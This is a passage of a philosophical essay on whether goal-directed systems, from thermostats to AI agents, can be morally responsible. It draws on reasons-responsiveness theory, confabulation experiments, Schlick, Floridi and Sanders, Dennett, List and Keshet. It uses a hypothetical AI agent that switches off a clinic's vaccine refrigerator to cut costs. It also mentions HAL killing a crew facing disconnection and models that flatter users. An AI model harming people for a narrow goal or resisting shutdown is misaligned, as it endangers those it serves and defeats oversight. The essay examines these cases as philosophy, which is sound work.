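The clerk must also have *acted on the reason she cites*. Suppose she really pulled the plug to spite the nurse who looks after the vaccines. Her story about saving money may be just as convincing, but if the manager believes it, he will mistake malice for a careless attempt to save money. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues suggest a way to tell the difference. A system *tracks* a reason if its behaviour would be different if the reason were different. If the clinic's electricity were free, a thrifty clerk would have left the plug alone, but a spiteful one would still have pulled it. The test can fail if the clerk was both thrifty and spiteful. She might have acted on both motives, but if either would have been enough, taking one away would have changed nothing.

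The third ability is to *change course when the justification fails*. Suppose the manager shows the clerk a delivery note. The vaccines are good for another year, and they cost more than the electricity the refrigerator will use in its lifetime. She should plug it back in at once, since some of the vaccines may still be usable. Instead, she reads the note, sincerely agrees that her reason was a bad one, and leaves the refrigerator unplugged. If she is just stubborn, she has the ability and isn't using it, which makes her conduct worse. But if a compulsion prevents her from acting on what she has just accepted, arguing with her won't help, and the manager should fit the lock instead.

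John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who developed the best-known reasons-responsiveness theory, similarly distinguish *receptivity*, recognising reasons, from *reactivity*, acting on them. The clerk with the compulsion is receptive to the reason for plugging the refrigerator back in, but doesn't react to it. On their account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a responsible person can miss some good reasons, but those she recognises must form an intelligible pattern, so that if she accepts one reason as sufficient she also accepts a stronger one, and some of them must be moral. A clerk who would keep the refrigerator on for a ten-pound discount, but not for the patients, would fail this last condition if she could never recognise a moral reason. JoJo may well fail it too, since he can presumably change his plans because they don't work, but not because they wrong somebody.

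The dog also changes course when its owner shouts at it, but only out of fear. What the clerk can do is change *because* she sees that her reason wasn't good enough. This usually saves a good deal of supervision. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can ask a human subordinate whether she sees why something matters, and correct her in conversation if she doesn't, whereas there is no guarantee that talking to an AI agent will change its underlying dispositions. (They would make the person who deploys the agent answerable for it.)

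### Invented answers

All this may seem to take people's answers too seriously. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed many psychological experiments and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In one experiment, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that position could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own behaviour mostly by relying on general ideas about what would plausibly cause it, which an observer could also do.

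Other psychologists thought this was too pessimistic. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts it with the view of Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports are a rich source of evidence about thinking, especially when combined with other data. Some critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report.

A later experiment observed the problem in individual people. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, participants pointed to the face they found more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had not chosen, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or as long as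 they liked to choose. Some saw pairs that looked fairly alike, and others saw pairs that didn't.

The participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Even those who had unlimited time to look at dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27 per cent. In interviews afterwards, people claimed to have spotted more of the swaps, which brought the overall figure to at most 26 per cent. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that these interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed and were too embarrassed to mention it.

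The rest explained a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found them just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some explanations can't have been true. A participant who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others described the woman originally chosen, for example by praising her smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found the same effect with jam and tea. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

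If people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice, a defender of the sufficiency thesis may ask why a goal-directed system must do better. If the clerk may be making up her answer, she seems no better able to answer for her action than a program that makes one up.

The experiments show that a fluent, confident answer is weak evidence of the reason someone acted on. People can produce a justification without having acted on it, and the experiments suggest that they often can't tell when they have done so. The experiments don't show that people never act on the reasons they give. The participants had some reason for choosing the first photograph, and they couldn't truthfully explain choosing the second because they hadn't chosen it. Johansson and colleagues mention the more radical possibility that invented explanations are normal even without a trick, but they don't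 claim to have established it. People also rarely need a reason for preferring a face or a jam. It would be more worrying if someone who had decided to keep the vaccines cold could be tricked into defending a decision to let them spoil.

The better reply is that answerability requires a standing capacity to examine one's motives and change what one does, not perfect self-knowledge. Suppose the clerk believes that she pulled the plug to save money, but she actually did it because she was irritated with the nurse. The manager points out that she left an electric heater running all weekend. She can see that this doesn't fit her explanation, ask herself what her real motive was, and decide whether it was any sort of reason for ruining the vaccines. She was wrong about her motive, but she can still help find it out and change what she does as a result. In a similar case from Smith, a man sincerely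 believes in equality but treats a woman's race as a reason not to hire her. His stated beliefs don't settle what he counts as a reason, and it still makes sense to ask him to justify his treatment of her.

Smith accepts the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that many moral reactions come before the reasoning. She thinks a quick reaction may still contain a judgment about reasons, though she admits that no experiment has settled whether it does. It would be a serious problem for her view if people's judgments about reasons hardly ever affected what they did, since the clerk's agreement with the manager would then make no difference to the plug. Errors about past motives, even frequent ones, are a much smaller problem.

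If we accept the reply, we also lose the most convenient way of finding out whether someone is answerable. The manager can't rely on how good the clerk's explanation sounds. He has to look at what she does when the reasons change, and whether she acts differently after losing the argument. The same caution applies to a program's explanation of its own behaviour, and we need experiments on the programs themselves to find out whether such explanations are accurate.

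## Does anyone hold that goal-directed behaviour is enough?

Hardly any philosophers seem to have claimed that a system is morally responsible simply because it pursues a goal, but two well-known views are close enough to that claim to be worth testing. Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart justified praise and blame by their influence on future conduct, and the conduct of many machines is easy to influence. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that software can be a moral agent without having a mind.

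### Blame as education

Schlick was a leading member of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who thought that many traditional problems came from the misuse of words. He thought free will was one of these problems, and Bonicalzi (2024) explains in *Free Will* that Schlick traced it to a confusion between two kinds of law. The laws of a country compel people to do things they may not want to do, but laws of nature only describe what happens. So even if psychological laws cover the clerk's decision to unplug the refrigerator, they haven't forced her to make it. On his view, she is free as long as nothing stops her from acting on her desires.

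He then explained responsibility in terms of punishment. He thought a civilised society should punish to give the offender a motive not to repeat the act and other people a motive not to copy it, rather than as retribution. On this view, the person responsible is the one to whom the motive should be applied. If a burglar forces the clerk at gunpoint to unplug the refrigerator, punishing her is useless because she would do the same if threatened again. The burglar is the one to punish, because his motives need to change.

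Smart gave a similar account in *Free Will, Praise and Blame* (1961). In his example, a teacher whose pupil hasn't done his homework should find out whether the boy is lazy or can't do it, because threats may work on a lazy boy but are pointless if the work is beyond him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smart thought that blaming someone combines a negative assessment, which he called *dispraise*, with the belief that the person would have acted differently if given a motive to do so.

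This theory seems to make some machines responsible too:

1. An agent is responsible for an action if a penalty could give it a motive not to repeat that action.
2. A penalty gives an agent such a motive if it makes the agent less likely to repeat the action.
3. Penalties make some goal-directed machines less likely to repeat what they did.
4. So those machines are responsible for what they did.

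The argument doesn't apply to the thermostat. Somebody can turn the dial back, but no penalty will make the thermostat less likely to hold the refrigerator at 15 degrees. So even if every step is true, the argument shows only that pursuing a goal *and learning from penalties* is enough for moral responsibility.

Campbell (1951), in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, thought that Schlick's theory already failed for animals and people, before any question of machines arose. A dog that steals its master's chops can learn from punishment to leave them alone, so Schlick should hold it morally responsible, but nobody thinks it is. Campbell also pointed out that we blame the dead, whom punishment cannot influence. We make allowances for people with a terrible upbringing, although they may be as easy to influence as anyone else. And we may want to deter someone we admire, such as a sincere but muddled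 man who suffers for doing what he thinks is his duty and endangers the public in the process.

Bonicalzi thinks Schlick can answer part of this, because what matters to him is that one could in theory identify the agent in whom the causes of the action came together, even if no one can reach that agent now. This may answer the objection about the dead. Campbell had considered a similar reply and thought Schlick couldn't use it, since Schlick cared about responsibility only as a way to control future conduct. In any case, Schlick's answer doesn't explain why we don't blame the dog, which we can easily reach and which learns quickly. Campbell's own explanation was that the dog couldn't have acted otherwise, because its theft was a link in an unbroken chain of causes. Someone who thinks blame is compatible with determinism will reject that explanation but still needs another.

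### Penalising a program

The simple program that learned to switch off appliances at night can also learn from penalties. Suppose it keeps a separate probability *p* for the refrigerator, and rewards have raised *p* to 0.99. After the vaccines spoil, the clinic changes the scoring. Switching off the refrigerator now brings a penalty instead of a reward, and each penalty cuts *p* by a fifth:

new *p* = 0.8 × *p*

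The first penalty lowers *p* from 0.99 to about 0.79, and the second lowers it to about 0.63. After ten penalties it is about 0.11, and after twenty about 0.01. These penalties are better at stopping an offender from repeating an offence than most punishments of people are.

On Smart's account, lowering the program's score could easily go along with blaming it. The engineer who changes the scoring may think that the program did badly and that it would have left the refrigerator on if the scoring had been different. If being open to a different score counts as being open to a motive, she has blamed the program, and correctly. But it is more natural to think that Smart's account has left something out.

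The penalty doesn't depend on anybody's judgment of the program, since an automatic check on the refrigerator's temperature could enter the same number. In many training methods, a given score isn't always a penalty. These methods use only the difference between a score and the average, so a score of 0 discourages an action if the average is 1 and encourages it if the average is −1. Withholding a bonus from the clerk might cost her as much as fining her, but she would take the fine to mean that she had done wrong, and she could dispute it. The program can't interpret its score as a judgment that it did wrong.

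The clinic's AI agent raises a further difficulty for Schlick's theory. A language model's learned numbers usually stay fixed while it works, so a complaint to the agent may affect only that conversation. The developer could penalise the behaviour in later training, which would produce a somewhat different model. The theory might then imply that the agent is responsible if its developer is going to retrain it, but not if the developer has gone bankrupt. Or it might imply that the agent is responsible either way, because someone could retrain it in principle. Both answers depend on the prospect of retraining, which has little to do with what happened to the vaccines.

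A follower of Schlick could avoid this by rejecting the second step. Perhaps a penalty gives an agent a *motive* only if the agent expects it and wants to avoid it, as the clerk might want to avoid a reprimand. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) make a related point about officials in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They argue that anyone taking part in a system of justice must respond to penalties, and that people do so partly because they can consciously suffer and don't want to spend their limited years in jail. They present this as a requirement for taking part, not as a full account of responsibility. Understanding motive this way probably excludes the simple program, but it adds a condition to goal-directedness and again includes the dog, which may well expect a blow and want to avoid it.

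### Managing and holding responsible

Strawson wrote *Freedom and Resentment* partly against this theory. He called its defenders optimists because determinism didn't worry them. He objected that the only reason they gave for blaming people was that it works. Lowering a program's score is literally training, and Strawson counted training people as part of the objective attitude. If he is right, the theory describes how people treat someone they aren't holding responsible.

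R. Jay Wallace adds that blame is directed at a particular person for a past wrong, whereas a policy of influencing behaviour applies to anyone it can influence. If publicly reprimanding the nurse, who had done nothing, would make every clerk in the region more careful, the theory seems to justify it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* describes the opposite problem, in which a wrongdoer takes criticism badly and would behave better if people flattered him. On this theory, they should flatter him. They could still criticise him behind his back to let others know what he is like, but he would deserve this only in the sense that a cracked mug deserves criticism.

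A consequentialist can answer by separating the question of why a society should have the practice of blame from the question of whom to blame within it. Perhaps people treat one another better in a society where they resent wrongdoing and where only wrongdoers are open to blame. These effects would then justify the practice, but the manager needn't think about them when he is angry with the clerk, and he would break the practice's rules if he blamed the nurse.

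Manuel Vargas has developed the best-known theory of this sort. He argues that practices of praise and blame are justified because they help people gain the abilities that moral agency requires. Victoria McGeer and Anneli Jefferson hold related views, while Richard Arneson has defended a view closer to Smart's. Vargas's theory is a clear improvement on Schlick's because it can explain why the manager should argue with the clerk and not just frighten her. Arguing gives the clerk practice in seeing what matters and acting on it.

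But Vargas's theory improves on Schlick's by specifying that blame is supposed to work on an agent's ability to recognise moral considerations and act on them. The program's *p* fell from 0.99 to 0.01 without the program recognising any moral consideration. If training ever gave a machine this ability, Vargas might well count it as responsible, but he would do so because of the ability, which is much more than having a goal or responding to penalties. Schlick's cruder theory would suit a defender of the sufficiency thesis better, but it implies that the dog is responsible for the chops.

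### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders started from harms that don't fit well into the old division between moral evils, which people commit, such as torture, and natural evils, such as earthquakes. In *Artificial Evil* (2001), they described the harm that autonomous software does as a hybrid of the two. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they proposed that such software can itself be a moral agent.

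Their proposal relies on the idea of a *level of abstraction*, which is roughly a choice of which features of a thing to observe. Someone buying a refrigerator looks at its size and price, and a repairer looks at the pressure of the coolant. Neither of them is wrong about the refrigerator, but some questions have different answers at different levels. Floridi and Sanders think that "Is it an agent?" is one of these questions. At a given level, an agent must be

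- *interactive*, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state,
- *autonomous*, meaning that it can also change its state without a stimulus, and
- *adaptable*, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Suppose the clinic's staff can observe only the sockets, the appliances and the electricity bill. At their level, the learning program meets all three criteria. It reacts when someone plugs in a heater, it switches things off in the night when nothing visible has prompted it, and its habits change over the weeks. But its engineer can also see *p* and the formulas that update it. At her level, *p* is just one more part of the program's state, and the formulas never change. So the program isn't adaptable at her level, and therefore isn't an agent. (The thermostat isn't an agent even at the staff's level. It changes only when the temperature does, and always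 by the same rule.)

Moral agency also requires that the agent can do good or evil. Floridi and Sanders define these by a *threshold* on the quantities one can observe at the chosen level. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. If the threshold is that the vaccines must stay between 2 and 8 degrees, the AI agent that switched off the refrigerator is evil. Here "evil" means only that the agent's action took the vaccines outside a temperature range that somebody chose.

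Floridi and Sanders claim that three criteria, interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, along with the power to do good or harm, suffice for moral agency in their sense. They don't refer to goals in any of these three criteria, and they don't claim that pursuing a goal suffices for anything. They considered the objection that artificial agents have no goals of their own, and replied that goal-directed behaviour could easily be added to the list, because software can have that too. Adding it wouldn't help anyone tell people and programs apart.

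They also say explicitly that moral agency in this sense doesn't bring responsibility with it. They want to allow for moral agents "not necessarily exhibiting free will, mental states or responsibility". They call such agents *accountable*, meaning only that the agents are sources of good or evil, which is much weaker than being open to blame or sanctions. Their example is search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives and are praised for it. The dogs are playing a game, and they aren't responsible for the people they save. Floridi and Sanders suggest repairing, isolating or deleting programs that do evil, all of which Strawson would call management.

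Floridi and Sanders played down consciousness and free will in attributing moral agency, and set responsibility aside. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, misses this distinction and reports that they played down consciousness and free will in attributing responsibility.

Their choice of words probably encourages the mistake. Brey (2014) points out that a moral agent is usually understood to be responsible, and prefers to call artefacts *moral factors*. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, objects instead to their use of levels. It argues that a program following a table of instructions it can't modify isn't a moral agent at the designer's level, and that the designer is fully responsible for what it does. Floridi and Sanders could accept that the program is an agent at one level and not at another, since that is their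 own view. But blame can't vary between levels. If the clerk is to blame for the vaccines, she doesn't become blameless when a neurologist examines her, unless the neurologist finds something wrong.

### The robot nurse and HAL

John Sullins set stricter conditions for moral agency than Floridi and Sanders did. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006), he proposed three. The robot must be autonomous in the engineers' sense that nobody else is directly controlling it. Its behaviour must be complex enough to seem deliberate. And it must be in a position of responsibility, so that we can make sense of its behaviour only by supposing that it has duties to someone. His example was a robot that does a nurse's work and seems to understand its role in looking after patients. He thought such a robot would be a moral agent even if it wasn't a person.

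Pursuing a goal might be enough for a robot to pass the first two tests, but not the third. A machine could carry trays to patients all day without seeming to understand that it had any duty to them. The responsibility in the third test is also the kind that comes with a job, like the practice manager's responsibility for the refrigerator. A robot that fails in a duty may be to blame, but only if it could have understood and acted on the reasons for doing better. Sullins's opponents dispute whether *seeming* to understand those reasons is enough.

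In *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), Daniel Dennett requires much more than a goal for moral responsibility, though he is willing to take the intentional stance even toward a thermostat. He compares HAL, the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that had recently won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue had a goal and pursued it better than almost anyone alive. Dennett gives the computer itself the credit for winning, since none of its designers could have beaten Kasparov.

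Yet Dennett doesn't think Deep Blue could be morally responsible for anything, because responsibility requires *higher-order intentionality*, or beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires. Deep Blue kept track of which moves it had already examined, but it couldn't notice, criticise and change the principles behind its own play. HAL, as the film portrays it, apparently could. Dennett therefore thinks it makes sense to ask whether HAL was guilty of murder, and whether the crew's plan to disconnect it gave it an excuse. His condition resembles Frankfurt's, and he claims only that it is necessary for responsibility. So he doesn't hold that goal-directed behaviour is enough, although he thinks a machine could in principle be to blame.

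### Moral entities, and a change of subject

Deborah Johnson, by contrast, argues that computers are not moral agents. In *Computer systems* (Johnson 2006), she sets out five conditions of the traditional account of moral agency and argues that computers meet four of them. A computer's behaviour can have internal causes, for example, and can help or harm someone. But Johnson thinks that computers have no mental states. Even if we described them as having some, she says, they would lack *intendings to act*, which come from an agent's freedom. The AI agent that switched off the refrigerator had internal states that led to the command, but on her view none of these was an intending to act.

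Johnson calls computers *moral entities* rather than morally neutral objects because, unlike a falling rock, a computer is built and used for a purpose, and that purpose shapes what it does. Computers are part of what people do with them, so they are open to moral assessment along with their designers and users. For Johnson, then, a built-in purpose is enough to bring a computer, and presumably the thermostat, within the scope of morality, but it doesn't make either of them blameworthy.

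Johnson's claim that computers *cannot* be moral agents is harder to defend, because it depends on what freedom is and why no machine could have it. A follower of Schlick would say that a program is free when nothing prevents it from doing what it is set to do, so Johnson would need to show that this isn't the freedom that matters. She may well be right, but most people who think machines could be moral agents already disagree with her about freedom or minds.

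In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe think the debate is stuck between one side that insists on something like consciousness or free will and another that is satisfied if a system functions in the right way. They find this argument confused and of little practical use. Instead of asking which conditions a moral agent must meet, they would ask how far people *should* include artificial systems in practices that normally assume moral agency and responsibility. For example, should the clinic give the AI agent a task that it would otherwise give only to someone who could be held to account for it?

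Their complaint about confusion is fair, as the trouble over "accountable" shows, and the clinic has to decide what to do about its sockets whether or not philosophers agree. But the old question tends to come back, because one of the practices is blame, and whether to include a system in it depends partly on whether blaming the system would be fair or have any point. To find that out, one has to ask what the system can understand and whether it can change its conduct as a result.

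The same problem affects an argument that comes closer than any of these to making machines responsible. Stahl, in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), reports the suggestion that we need to ascribe moral responsibility to computers, as a manageable solution, because we can't trace everything they do back to human actions. This argument relies on people's need for something to blame, not on the machine's pursuit of a goal. That need doesn't make a computer responsible, just as wanting to blame a storm for uninsured damage wouldn't make the storm responsible.

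## Can a designed system control and own the ends it pursues?

Suppose the manager learns that a hypnotist had planted the clerk's passion for saving money a week earlier. She may still weigh reasons well and change course when those reasons fail, but he would hesitate to blame her. Fischer and Ravizza, who distinguish recognising reasons from acting on them, wanted their theory to explain this hesitation too. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they hold that a person has the control needed for responsibility only if the mechanism behind her action was *moderately reasons-responsive* and *her own*. They use "mechanism" to mean a process that leads to action, such as deliberation, habit or an irresistible urge. A designed system could fail either condition.

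### How responsive a mechanism must be

Fischer and Ravizza look at the mechanism, rather than whether the person could have acted otherwise, because of a kind of case Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Suppose the nurse has secretly put a device in the clerk's brain that will make the clerk pull the plug if she shows any sign of leaving it alone. She shows no such sign and pulls the plug to save money, so the device never switches on. She couldn't have avoided pulling it, but she seems as much to blame as she would be without the device.

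To test a mechanism, one keeps it the same and changes the reasons. The test covers all the situations in which the same mechanism operates and the agent has sufficient reason to do something else.

- The mechanism is *strongly* responsive if she would recognise that reason and act on it in every one of these situations.
- It is *weakly* responsive if she would do so in at least one.
- It is *moderately* responsive if she would recognise such reasons in an intelligible pattern, some of them moral, and would act on at least one.

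Strong responsiveness is too strict a condition for moral responsibility. A clerk who gives in to temptation isn't strongly responsive, yet people blame her because she knew she ought to leave the plug alone. Weak responsiveness is too easy to meet. A clerk who would leave the refrigerator on if the vaccines were worth exactly 1,000 pounds, but not if they were worth more, is weakly responsive, although she hardly seems to understand what a reason is.

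The moderate standard requires only a weak ability to act on reasons, because Fischer and Ravizza think a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Alfred Mele objected with the case of a man whose agoraphobia keeps him from his daughter's wedding next door, though he would leave the house if it were on fire. It seems harsh to say he could have gone to the wedding, so the standard may need to be a little stricter.

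A thermostat is not weakly responsive to reasons, though it can look that way. It leaves the compressor off when the cabinet is already cold, which is a good reason not to run it. But the definition also requires the agent to *recognise* the reason, and a metal strip that bends as it cools doesn't recognise anything.

A chess engine does much better. It will give up a pawn to save a knight or a queen, so its moves fit an intelligible pattern. If we count that as recognising reasons, it comes close to strong responsiveness within chess. But none of its reasons is moral. It would play the same moves against a sick child who badly needed a win. A programmer could make it lose to children, but that would change the mechanism, which the test requires us to hold fixed.

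The clinic's AI agent is harder to classify because it can read. One could test it by keeping the model and the request the same and changing only what the refrigerator holds: soft drinks, vaccines that expired last year, vaccines that patients need on Monday, or a visitor's insulin. If the agent switched the refrigerator off when it held drinks but left it on when it held insulin or usable vaccines, its choices would begin to show an intelligible pattern. If it protected the vaccines but not the insulin, it might only be matching a word on a list of protected items.

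It isn't always clear what counts as the same mechanism, though. Retraining changes the learned numbers, so it seems to produce a new mechanism. A typed message saying that patients need the vaccines doesn't change them, so it seems to give the old mechanism a new reason. A long set of instructions from the developer is harder to classify, because it can change an agent's behaviour a great deal without any retraining. Fischer and Ravizza have no general rule for telling mechanisms apart, even in people, and rely on cases that seem clear.

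Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, thinks that current language models are already somewhat responsive to reasons. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. Her example is judging a friend's mediocre novel, where complete honesty isn't very helpful but flattery would be dishonest. No fixed rule settles such cases, so she argues that a model must track what the user wants and weigh it against other considerations. She then asks why a model that can respond to someone else's reasons couldn't also respond to its own.

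One answer is that a model may use the user's wishes to predict a good response without treating them as reasons, as skilled flatterers do with people's wishes. Her standard is also low. She holds that weak responsiveness is enough in people and machines because no agent is perfectly rational. That is a good argument against requiring strong responsiveness, but it doesn't favour the weak standard over the moderate one.

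### List's three conditions for free will

Fischer and Ravizza don't require that an agent could have done otherwise, but List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, does. He counts a system as having free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: it acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it has more than one course of action open to it.
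- *Causal control*: those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

An adult signing a contract normally meets all three conditions, while a sleepwalker doesn't. List would judge whether an AI system meets them by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to treat it as an agent that does. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, except that List treats the usefulness of the stance as evidence that a system really has beliefs and goals, much as the success of physics is evidence that gravity is real.

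Critics reply that language models are "stochastic parrots" that give different answers to different users, so they have no stable beliefs. List, following Levinstein and Herrmann, answers that training rewards a model for predicting text, and an accurate internal picture of the world may help it do so. Whether a model has beliefs is therefore largely a question for experiments.

The second condition looks harder, because a computer's detailed state usually fixes what it does next. List answers that what is possible depends on how finely one describes the system. Take a toy program with two detailed states that nobody could tell apart by talking about its goals:

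| Detailed state | Description as an agent | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Considering whether to switch the refrigerator off | Switches it off |
| 2 | Considering whether to switch the refrigerator off | Leaves it on |

Although each detailed state of the program has only one possible successor, the less detailed state "considering whether to switch the refrigerator off" has two. So when we describe the program as an agent, it could switch the refrigerator off or leave it on. List thinks this level of description is the relevant one for people too.

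Even a coin in the air has this kind of possibility, since it can land either way if described roughly enough. List can reply that the coin isn't an agent and so fails his first condition. A harder objection is that the clerk was in state 1, so leaving the plug alone was never open to *her* that morning. List would say that this objection mixes two levels of description, but a libertarian will probably think that what matters is whether state 1 left her that option.

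A goal causally controls an act only if the system wouldn't have acted that way without the goal, and still would have with it in other similar circumstances. Both conditions seem plausible for the AI agent that switched off the refrigerator to cut the bill. By contrast, a tiny change to one of its billions of learned numbers would probably have made no difference, so the goal explains the act better than any list of numbers.

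List denies that a thermostat or a chess computer has free will, because we can explain both at least as simply without mentioning choice. This argument is weaker for the chess computer, since a modern engine may evaluate positions with a large trained network, and in practice the best way to predict its move is to assume that it wants to win. List accepts that if a system is too complex to explain workably without mentioning choice, the same case for free will applies to it as to people. So some chess engines may pass his test, unless he adds a requirement about the range of things an agent can care about. He does say that free will comes in degrees, and an engine's would be very narrow.

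List reports that in 2025 Frank Martela used List's conditions to argue that agents built on language models already have "functional free will". List himself aims to say what would count as free will in AI, and he leaves open whether any present system has it. He also dislikes Martela's label because it might suggest an inferior kind of free will.

Even if Martela is right, it doesn't follow that the AI agent is to blame for the vaccines. List says that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. He thinks that great apes plausibly have free will but that animals largely lack the capacity for moral thought. The sufficiency thesis therefore fails even on a theory that makes it relatively easy for machines to count as having free will.

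### Whether sampling excludes commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models have no free will of the kind that matters. A language model gives every possible next piece of text a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability = e^(score ÷ *T*) ÷ the sum of e^(score ÷ *T*) over all the candidates

*T*, the *temperature*, is a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even. Suppose the text so far is "The refrigerator should be" and there are only three candidates:

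| Next word | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| on | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| closed | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a random draw picks one according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore lead to different results, which may look like a choice between alternatives. Keshet replies that randomness makes an output unpredictable but doesn't make anyone its author.

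That is right, but it doesn't take us far. An operator can tell the program always to take the likeliest word, which removes the randomness and leaves the rest of the process in place. If the agent chooses anything, it presumably does so in the work that produces the scores, or over many sentences of reasoning. Keshet has a broader argument that covers this as well:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
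2. Bearing commitments requires *intrinsic intentionality* and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
3. An agent of this kind has the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and can't take their actions as their own.
5. So they are not morally responsible.

A thought has intrinsic intentionality if it is about something *for the thinker*. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought about a dog, and she is mistaken if no dog is there. A thermometer's reading of 22 degrees is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but hasn't made a mistake.

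The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Keshet supports this step by describing how the models learn statistical patterns in text and turn one string of symbols into another. Keshet thinks that even when a model writes out several lines of reasoning and picks the best, it selects by likelihood or by a scoring rule and doesn't weigh reasons *as* reasons.

A neuroscientist could describe the clerk's brain the same way. Each neuron combines the signals that reach it and either fires or doesn't, with some randomness. Experience has adjusted the strength of the connections between neurons. No neuron weighs a reason or makes a promise. If such a description ruled out commitment, it would rule out the clerk's commitment too. List quotes Dennett's similar point that each of us consists of trillions of mindless little robots "and nothing else".

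Keshet could accept this, because the paper allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis. But then the low-level description can't settle the matter, and Keshet needs some difference between models and brains. The paper's proposed difference is that the clerk has touched cold things and met sick people, whereas a model that has learned only from text knows words through other words. This difference is real, but people also learn a great deal about vaccines by reading, and the difference is less clear for systems with cameras and microphones. Keshet answers that such systems still rely too heavily on text, which sounds more like a fault that engineers might reduce than a proof that they can't succeed.

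Keshet also says that developers don't use sampling during training. That fits the first stage of training, but in the later stage developers often reward outputs sampled from the model. This weakens the view that the model merely copies patterns, though it doesn't show that the model commits itself to anything.

Keshet's stronger argument is that a model may write that one ought to keep promises, and later justify breaking them, without trying to reconcile the two. A person who commits on Monday to keeping the vaccines cold still treats the matter as settled on Tuesday because of that commitment. She resists small temptations to reopen the question, and if she fails, she sees the failure as hers. We could look for this kind of commitment in an AI agent. If it were missing, Keshet's conclusion would be well supported, but the support would come from the agent's behavior over time, not from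 how it produces its next word.

### Professor Plum and Ernie

The hypnotised clerk has all the control she ever had, but the source of her motive seems wrong. Fischer and Ravizza say that a person makes a mechanism her own by *taking responsibility* for it, usually gradually as she grows up. She must see her choices as making a difference in the world, accept that others may fairly praise or blame her for them, and base this view of herself on evidence. The clerk took responsibility for her ordinary deliberation long ago, but not for deliberation that a hypnotist has tampered with.

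The third requirement excludes someone in whom a scientist has implanted the right view of herself. This matters for AI agents because a developer could easily train one to write "I take full responsibility for the vaccines". Parents also train children to say such things, but a child who knocks over a glass can see that she did it, and over the years she learns that other people's complaints are often justified. Training an agent to write the sentence without such evidence wouldn't make the agent's mechanism its own.

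Derk Pereboom thinks no condition of this sort is enough. He describes four cases in which Professor Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons. The 2014 versions go roughly as follows.

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by radio. Just before he thinks about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he would often reason selfishly.
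3. Plum's family and community trained him, when he was too young to resist, to reason in that way.
4. Plum grew up normally in a world where earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything.

In all four cases Plum acts in character, wants to be moved by the desire he acts on, and can respond to reasons, including moral ones. Pereboom thinks Plum is plainly not responsible in the first case. He finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth either.

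Some compatibilists look for a difference between the cases. Fischer and Ravizza could say that in the first case the button brings in a mechanism that Plum never made his own. This is harder to say about the second case, where he has lived with the same mechanism all his life. Others, including Michael McKenna, reason through the cases in reverse. If an ordinary person in a determined world can be responsible, and nothing relevant changes between the cases, then perhaps Plum is responsible even in the first case, strange as that sounds.

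Mele's zygote argument leaves out the neuroscientists, who are a distraction. In a deterministic world, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out which fertilised egg would grow into a man who will bring it about, and assembles that egg in a woman's body. The child, Ernie, grows up normally and becomes a thoughtful, self-controlled adult. When the time comes, he decides, after careful thought, to do what Diana planned. If Ernie isn't responsible because of how he began, and if his beginning doesn't differ in any way that matters from anyone else's in such a world, then nobody in a deterministic world is responsible. Mele doesn't claim to know whether the first premise is true.

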